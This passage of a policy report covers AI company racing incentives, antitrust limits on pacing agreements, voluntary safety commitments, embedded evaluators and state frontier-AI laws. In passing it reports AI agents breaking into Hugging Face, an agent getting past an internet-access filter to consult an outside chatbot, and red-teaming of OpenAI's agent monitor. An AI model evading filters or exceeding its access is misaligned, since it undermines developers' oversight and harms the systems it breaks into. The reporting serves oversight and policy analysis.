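| Low advantage | Lowers the 5 or 3 for racing alone | Penalties |
| Shared downside | Lowers the 2 for racing together | Evidence that an accident would hurt every company |

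They concluded that a race to the bottom is not inevitable, and recommended correcting exaggerated beliefs about AI races, working together on research, opening development to oversight and rewarding high safety standards. Their account is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast because it doesn't specify how much of any factor would be enough.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race between countries to superintelligence is closer to the stag hunt, because the more powerful the technology is, the worse it would be for everyone to lose control of it. That reasoning also applies to companies, but only if their leaders believe in the danger.

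### Where real companies differ from the models

Many AI companies don't want to hold back. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang seem to think that racing is better for everyone, themselves included, and a company that believes this would race even if it trusted its rivals to hold back. Their views also affect companies that do fear the technology. Anthropic might consider itself in a stag hunt, where each company does best if all of them hold back, and still race because it expects Meta to.

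Real companies also meet repeatedly, which should make cooperation easier. Suppose the two companies in the prisoner's dilemma play repeatedly, and each paces until the other races, then races forever. A company that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. If the chance of another round is δ, pacing is at least as good as cheating when 4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3, or at least a one-in-three chance of meeting again.

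But recursive self-improvement threatens this kind of cooperation. If a company thinks its next model could put it permanently ahead, it won't expect rivals to be able to punish it later. Companies would then find it hardest to hold back when runaway self-improvement seemed closest.

Owning part of a competitor reduces the rivalry in some cases. Microsoft trains its own models but also owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral's newsletter essay *The “Safety” Cartel*, so it gains something when OpenAI wins. In Armstrong's model, that means lower enmity and more safety, though the shareholding also gives competition lawyers a reason to worry.

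Dario Amodei thinks the models also underestimate what a careful company gains. His November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because they attract people. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

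In the stag hunt, this raises the payoff for pacing alone. If that payoff rose from 1 to 1.5, a company would need only a one-in-three chance that its rival would pace, instead of one in two, for pacing to be worthwhile. The mechanism is plausible, but Amodei's evidence is his own recollection, and a rival gives up much less by copying a published safety test than by copying a delay of several months. He also admits that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading accelerates the whole field.

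### What the companies have done

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The original pledge had applied regardless of what competitors did. The change is close to what Armstrong's model predicts, since a team in that model can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

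The change weakened Anthropic's commitment but may also have made it more believable, because rivals had reason to doubt that a company would stop and let them overtake it. But if every company pauses only when it is well ahead, none will pause in a close race.

#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work that summer without a promise from anyone else to do the same. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

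A longer interruption began in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on the 20th and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

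OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models during its pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first for a restricted group. These releases fit Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's complaint that OpenAI lost ground because of the pause. They don't show that either rival was exploiting it, because both companies must have trained their models well before it began. The slower pace Amodei called for also allows releases.

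#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic made a similar sacrifice in the autumn. Amodei disclosed on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Six weeks is most of the two-month lead that Zuckerberg values highly. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, though outsiders can't easily check what it would have earned otherwise.

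These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody ever holds back alone. But they are weak evidence that rivals can hold back together. OpenAI stopped because its own agents were misbehaving, and it made restarting depend on its own safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. Zuckerberg could fairly cite the pauses to support his view that companies will slow down on their own when they need to.

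Past delays were also short. Amodei wants to gain a year or two, and no company has yet held back for nearly that long. An unexpected delay of six weeks gives rivals little time to do the same, even if they want to. Companies would probably need to agree on the terms of a long slowdown in advance, which American law may forbid.

### Why the law distrusts an agreement to slow down

The two-company game could also describe two petrol stations. If both keep their prices high, they earn 4 each, but a station that undercuts the other earns 5. Competition law exists partly to keep them in that dilemma, because drivers benefit when the stations can't cooperate. The table shows only the companies' payoffs, so readers can't tell from it whether a pact would protect the public or cheat it.

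Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of them, such as price-fixing and plain agreements to produce less, as illegal per se, which means they won't consider any justification. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If it did, a safety argument probably wouldn't save the pact.

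In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competitors may agree to limit competition for the sake of safety. A society of engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices answered that Congress had chosen competition, and that a court could not excuse a restraint on the ground that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that defended an agreement to hold back as a safety measure would be making the same kind of argument, though they could say that the danger from AI is far greater.

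A company that loses an antitrust case can owe its customers three times their losses. It also can't be sure which standard a judge will apply, so its lawyers may advise it to avoid discussions that are in fact legal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of liability may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests.

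#### What companies can probably do

The legal risk depends mostly on how much freedom each company gives up. An article in Lawfare explains that a company that pauses by itself runs little risk, because violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. The article also discusses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer stops work on a model if it fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told, and they pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to join the pause, the legal risk is fairly low. The more firmly the companies commit beforehand, the more the scheme looks like a restraint of trade.

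Rival companies take less legal risk by sharing information about threats or testing models together than by agreeing to slow development. They can tell each other how an attack on a model works without agreeing on when to train the next one. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers both information sharing and joint testing lawful under the rule of reason, according to the Legal 500 column *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). Álvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, agree that companies need no antitrust exemption to collaborate on safety. But Vinson & Elkins thinks the rule of reason is a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation.

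Companies have been cautious even about the safer kinds of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that generally favours light regulation, cites a suggestion that antitrust fears may discourage similar tests on unreleased models, where they would help most. Companies have other reasons to keep unreleased models from rivals, so the law may not be the main obstacle.

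Federal guidance used to help a little. In 2000 the antitrust agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for collaborations they would normally leave alone. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without a replacement. When the agencies later asked for comments on new ones, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained about the gap and asked for specific guidance on AI safety.

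#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs say Amodei made the offer in his essay on 12 September and his rivals accepted it the same day with public messages of support. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country, who they say will get less for their money.

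The subscribers object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The evidence for the alleged agreement looks weak. Elon Musk's whole reply, "Dario is right", doesn't commit SpaceXAI to delay anything, and the September releases suggest that nobody had promised to stop releasing models. Altman gave the subscribers better evidence when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before beginning to build confidence in its safety. But he could have meant the embedded evaluators, which each company can let in without consulting its rivals. In mid-November the case was still before the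 court. Even if the companies win, the suit shows how quickly a public discussion of pacing can be used as evidence against the people taking part.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, had already proposed something broader. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which they introduced in July, would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

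- Companies could share information or help one another in good faith to deal with an AI security risk.
- They could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce such a risk, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the planned restriction.

Senator Adam Schiff's office presents the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) mainly as a defence against Chinese companies that copy American models. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. But the bill also covers AI that could help people make biological or cyber weapons, damage critical infrastructure or escape human control, and AI that could improve itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these. It could therefore protect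 an agreement to wait before using a new model to build the next one.

A shared limit on log-perplexity would fit less well because the companies would have to describe a specific risk in their notice, and OpenAI's chief scientist says nobody knows which abilities will appear at the next score. They might cite loss of control in general, but a judge could find that too vague.

The exemption would also be a defence, so a company could still be sued and would then have to prove that it qualified. To do so, it would have to show that it had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had any purpose other than security. That would be hard for companies that make money from the same products. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a more careless developer take the lead.

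The bill would not require companies to join an agreement or punish them for leaving one. In a stag hunt, permission to talk might be enough, since the companies could use it to build the trust they need. They would still need a penalty in a prisoner's dilemma, either written into the agreement or imposed by the government.

#### Where the bill stands

Nine U.S. House members from both parties introduced a companion bill on 23 July. It went to the Judiciary Committee, and the tracking site FastDemocracy showed no further action as of late August. Google and Encode AI support the proposal. Encode AI, then called Encode Justice, also sponsored California's SB 1047.

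Supporters also tried a faster route, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in this year's bill. In early December, Congress was about to publish the final defence package, and no exemption had become law. Schiff's own bill will lapse in early January if this Congress doesn't pass it. His party will then control both chambers, but he would have to reintroduce it.

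Getting an exemption became politically harder after Amodei's essay. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under one. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

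#### Would it shelter a cartel?

Jordan Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that smaller companies such as Cohere fear that coordination on safety would let the leading companies limit competition. aicentral describes how a cartel could work without discussing prices. A company that helps set the safety threshold for a new ability also influences when a competitor's model may go on sale. The leading companies could choose a test that their own models already pass.

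Pacing could also be profitable. Training each new model is very expensive, and companies have to keep replacing their models because their rivals do. If they all agreed to wait six months, they could sell their current models for longer and delay the expense of training new ones. Customers would pay the same for less progress, which is what the subscribers allege.

Schiff's office says that price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would stay illegal, but the bill's clause ruling these out covers only information sharing, not agreements on delay. Companies would still have to prove that security was their exclusive purpose, and an agreement on prices would almost certainly fail that test. A shared rule that kept a competitor's model off the market for longer would be harder to classify, and a clause covering agreements on delay would have helped.

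Secrecy is a more serious weakness. The bill would require notice to the Justice Department but keep it from the public, and the companies could begin their slowdown without waiting for approval. Cohere might never learn of an agreement among its larger rivals, let alone be able to challenge it. Some details would have to stay secret, because a description of a dangerous ability could help an attacker. Congress could still require the companies to publish how long a delay will last and who is taking part. It could also make the agreement expire unless the Justice Department renewed it.

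## What joint commitments exist, and have companies kept them?

Rival AI companies made joint safety commitments long before Amodei asked them to slow down. Most of these commitments concern testing and disclosure, which raise fewer antitrust problems than an agreement on the pace of development. Of the five main commitments, only the European Union's Code of Practice is backed by a law that allows penalties against companies.

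| | Who signed | Main duties | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 companies by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect weights, share safety information, report what models can do | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; later Amazon and Meta | Safety research, good practice, sharing information | The members themselves | Nothing specified |
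| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework; don't develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's own limits | Each company | Nothing specified |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | More than 20 companies; xAI signed one chapter and Meta refused | Transparency, copyright, safety and security | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines under the EU's AI Act |
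| White House Accord (2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | The company's staff and board, and an auditor it hires | No legal penalty |

### The early promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of commitments on 21 July 2023, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined that September (White House, 2023), and the White House announced the following July that Apple had joined (White House, 2024).

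The companies promised to let both outsiders and their own staff test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. They meant these promises to last until regulation covered much the same issues. But the companies didn't specify who would audit them or hold them accountable, as AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) pointed out the day the promises were announced.

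After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the promises they had made to President Biden. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some said they would. Inflection said it would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Their refusal to comment shows how little a rival could rely on the promise, though it isn't evidence that either company had stopped testing its models.

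According to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum days after the first White House announcement to support safety research, work out good practice and share information with lawmakers, academics and other companies. In 2025 its members also agreed to warn one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum is useful for sharing information, but its aims are so general that a member could hardly fail to meet them.

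#### Seoul

Companies made more specific commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories also came from more countries, and included China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

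The Seoul text is a joint promise by most of the leading developers to stop, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals keep going. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to pause only when it has a significant lead is hard to reconcile with that promise. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Either company could answer that the Seoul text lets each signatory set its own limits and revise them, and nobody has the authority to decide whether that answer is good enough.

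### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes broadly worded duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to turn these duties into specific measures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations.

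A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each covered model. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. It has between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, with the two-day deadline applying to a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said other parts would harm innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

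Meta must still comply with the Act, even though it refused to sign the Code. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies to everyone, so a company outside the Code has to show by some other means that it complies. Signatories have a simpler way to prove compliance, and the Commission can count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start imposing fines in August 2026, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. A company that ignores the Code therefore risks legal penalties as well as embarrassment, which is why Meta and xAI argued about the wording.

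### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Huang. The accord therefore includes Meta and Nvidia, which oppose a coordinated slowdown, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. "Super intelligence" in the article's title is Trump's preferred name for AI.

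The signatories agreed to four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, during training and after release, and makes sure they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. Fourth, an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

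The first layer would have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. But the auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or send them to the government. The accord is weaker in that respect than the 2023 commitments, which included public reporting. Kumari observed in *US AI accord* that the signatories also didn't choose a common auditor or testing method. They agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

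On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and the White House announced some dates. Reuters listed them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

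Outsiders will easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but the minimum standards will be much harder to judge because each company writes its own. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirement. It gives nobody a power like the one California's attorney general used in November to sue OpenAI over what he alleged were 80 incidents showing a loss of control, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

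### What the compliance studies measured

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and searched for public evidence that each company had done what each item required. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

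The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%, so the other five averaged about 54%. The study could score only what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that told nobody about it would also have scored zero, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. Some signatories also sell software built on other people's models and may have few weights of their own to protect. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their promises, in a form that others can verify.

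METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' safety frameworks on features such as the abilities that trigger extra precautions, the protection of model weights, and the conditions for halting deployment or development. The December 2025 version covers twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments. It includes no framework from the other eight, ten months after the deadline. The comparison shows that the leading companies have adopted similar policies. METR didn't grade the policies, and it couldn't tell from the documents whether companies followed them.

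For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, eight outside experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba each received a D or D−. No company received higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

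The institute campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, so a company may reasonably object to its choice of questions. Someone who thinks the existential danger is imaginary will not care about a D grade for failing to plan for it. The grades also predate the break-ins of 2026.

#### Publishing a policy and following it

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety information about the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them. xAI had only a draft framework by the Paris deadline and promised a final version within three months. It missed that date and published the final version in August 2025, after it had released Grok 4.

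Neither company faced a formal penalty, and both eventually published what critics had asked for. Public pressure can apparently get a company to publish an overdue document, but it is much less useful when a company publishes a weak document on time, because few outsiders have the information to notice.

Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. In the spring of 2026, METR read that section along with unpublished material from Anthropic and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR 2026). METR was criticizing Anthropic's argument, and the risk may still have been low. But someone checking only whether Anthropic had published its report would have judged the company compliant.

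In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents inside the company. METR says they found several new weaknesses. An auditor who only compared OpenAI's conduct with its written policy would not have found these weaknesses, because a company can run the monitor it promised to run and still miss misbehavior.

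### Embedded evaluators in practice

Amodei's September proposal was meant to solve this problem by putting outsiders where they could see how a company behaves. Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), explaining that evaluators would watch models during training, talk to staff and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same.

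#### Anthropic

The partner was Accenture, a consulting firm. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. However, Accenture has other business with Anthropic to protect. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay directly for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to a laboratory should be embedded in it. In October, Anthropic set a similar standard in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may meet that standard and still have a reason to avoid offending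 a partner.

METR received much better access. Six of its employees have Anthropic computers and office space, and can see roughly as much of the company's internal systems as its own risk assessment teams can, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture.

The last of these exclusions could matter if, for example, a new design let a model do more of its thinking in a form that chain-of-thought monitors couldn't read. METR would want to know about the design, but Anthropic might consider it a trade secret. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that this kind of information regularly caused disputes.

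Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so METR seems to have won some concessions by holding out.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access than METR. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, so it is not yet embedded in the way METR is. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

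#### OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also set out procedures for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The table is based on the terms thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | What it examines | How long | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff say |
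| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; about eight more planned in 2027 | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

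The questions are serious and the organisations are capable. Apollo will even test whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert its controls during internal use, which no outsider could do with access only to a public product. OpenAI can ask Apollo for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI's programme nonetheless falls well short of what Altman promised. He had offered "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may interview. thezvi notes a larger omission: none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main reason for embedding assessors.

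Under the rule on interviews, if an engineer tells Apollo that managers skipped a required test, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo has no other proof, Apollo may only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it benefits the company most when the engineer is right and no other evidence exists.

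Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's public pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched auditors haggle over small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three may resent OpenAI, but they had also worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation and knew how such arrangements operate. OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its commitments to Trump under the White House Accord. It may well be right, since the accord requires only an outside evaluator for its controls and sets no level of access. OpenAI could therefore meet those commitments and still break Altman's pledge.

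#### What the evaluators say

Evaluators have gained some freedom during 2026. In June METR (2026) disclosed that it had examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. Four months later Anthropic stopped requiring METR to get that kind of approval. METR wants more from every developer, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about what evaluators could not see.

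Even with better access, evaluators would need enough people to use it. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in initially had two days on site and ended up with six. It had so much material that it delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Six METR employees at Anthropic will face a similar difficulty keeping up, because the company's own AI now does much of the work they are supposed to watch.

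There is little evidence yet on what embedding adds. METR published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting, on 20 October and 5 November, but the first came only five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access. Most of OpenAI's assessments won't finish until 2027. Commenting on Amodei's November essay, thezvi judged that both laboratories had done good things without delivering everything they promised, and he blamed the cost and annoyance of protecting trade secrets more than bad faith. That seems fair to Anthropic, but trade secrets are a weaker explanation for OpenAI's choice to leave its own compliance out of all four assessments.

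### The planned Standards Authority

Each evaluator now has to negotiate its own terms with the company it examines. A common body could set the terms for everyone, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing one. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on an idea from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The talks began before Amodei's September essay, according to people familiar with them cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

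Almost everything else about the plan comes from unnamed sources. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026) repeated the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* but said her publication had not verified it. The companies did not immediately answer Stocktwits' questions for *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

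According to that account, SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and decide what qualifications an auditor needs. It would also define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice. This could be its most useful job, since so many of the disputes over Seoul and the embedded evaluators are about what a company promised. The working group had not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to, because they thought the federal testing centre, CAISI, lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

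The companies had first wanted federal supervision, like that of FINRA, the brokers' regulator. According to Stan, the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House had reportedly told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. Some of their representatives still hoped for an official relationship later.

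The founders seem to want to look independent of any one political party. Candidates for chief executive reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who was Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject extremely well, but Barnes could end up advising on the qualifications that METR and its competitors must meet, and Christiano on the standards for OpenAI. Experts without such ties will be hard to find in a field this small, so SAFA would at least need rules on when an adviser must stand aside.

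The reports name no members beyond the three founders and describe no enforcement powers. Brokers that sell securities to the American public must submit to FINRA's oversight, but Meta or xAI could apparently release a model without joining SAFA. A founder that disliked a ruling could also leave, unless customers, insurers or governments began to require membership.

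## Can legislation bind all developers to the same rules?

A company can escape a state's law only by giving up business there, whereas it can leave a voluntary standards body at any time. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so a large developer can hardly avoid them all. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and AI companies disagree about whether a federal law should override the states.

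### What the three laws have in common

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act (whose final terms are in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share many definitions almost word for word. Each law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

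All three aim to prevent the same kind of disaster, a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

Large developers in all three states have the same core duties:

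- They publish a safety framework and obey it.
- They publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played.
- They send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.
- They report critical safety incidents.
- They make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

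The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, in outside checks and in how far a federal law could replace them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
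| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| What a federal law could replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, if the federal law also requires audits |

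The duty to obey a published framework is the biggest advance on the Seoul commitments. A company that ignores its own policy can now face a fine, where before it risked only criticism. But the company still writes the policy and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, and the law's text does not forbid such a change.

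New York's law may become stricter than the other two. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, whereas the others require them only to describe how they "approach" it. New York is also setting up an office, funded by the large developers, in its Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication.

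#### Where the duties are weak

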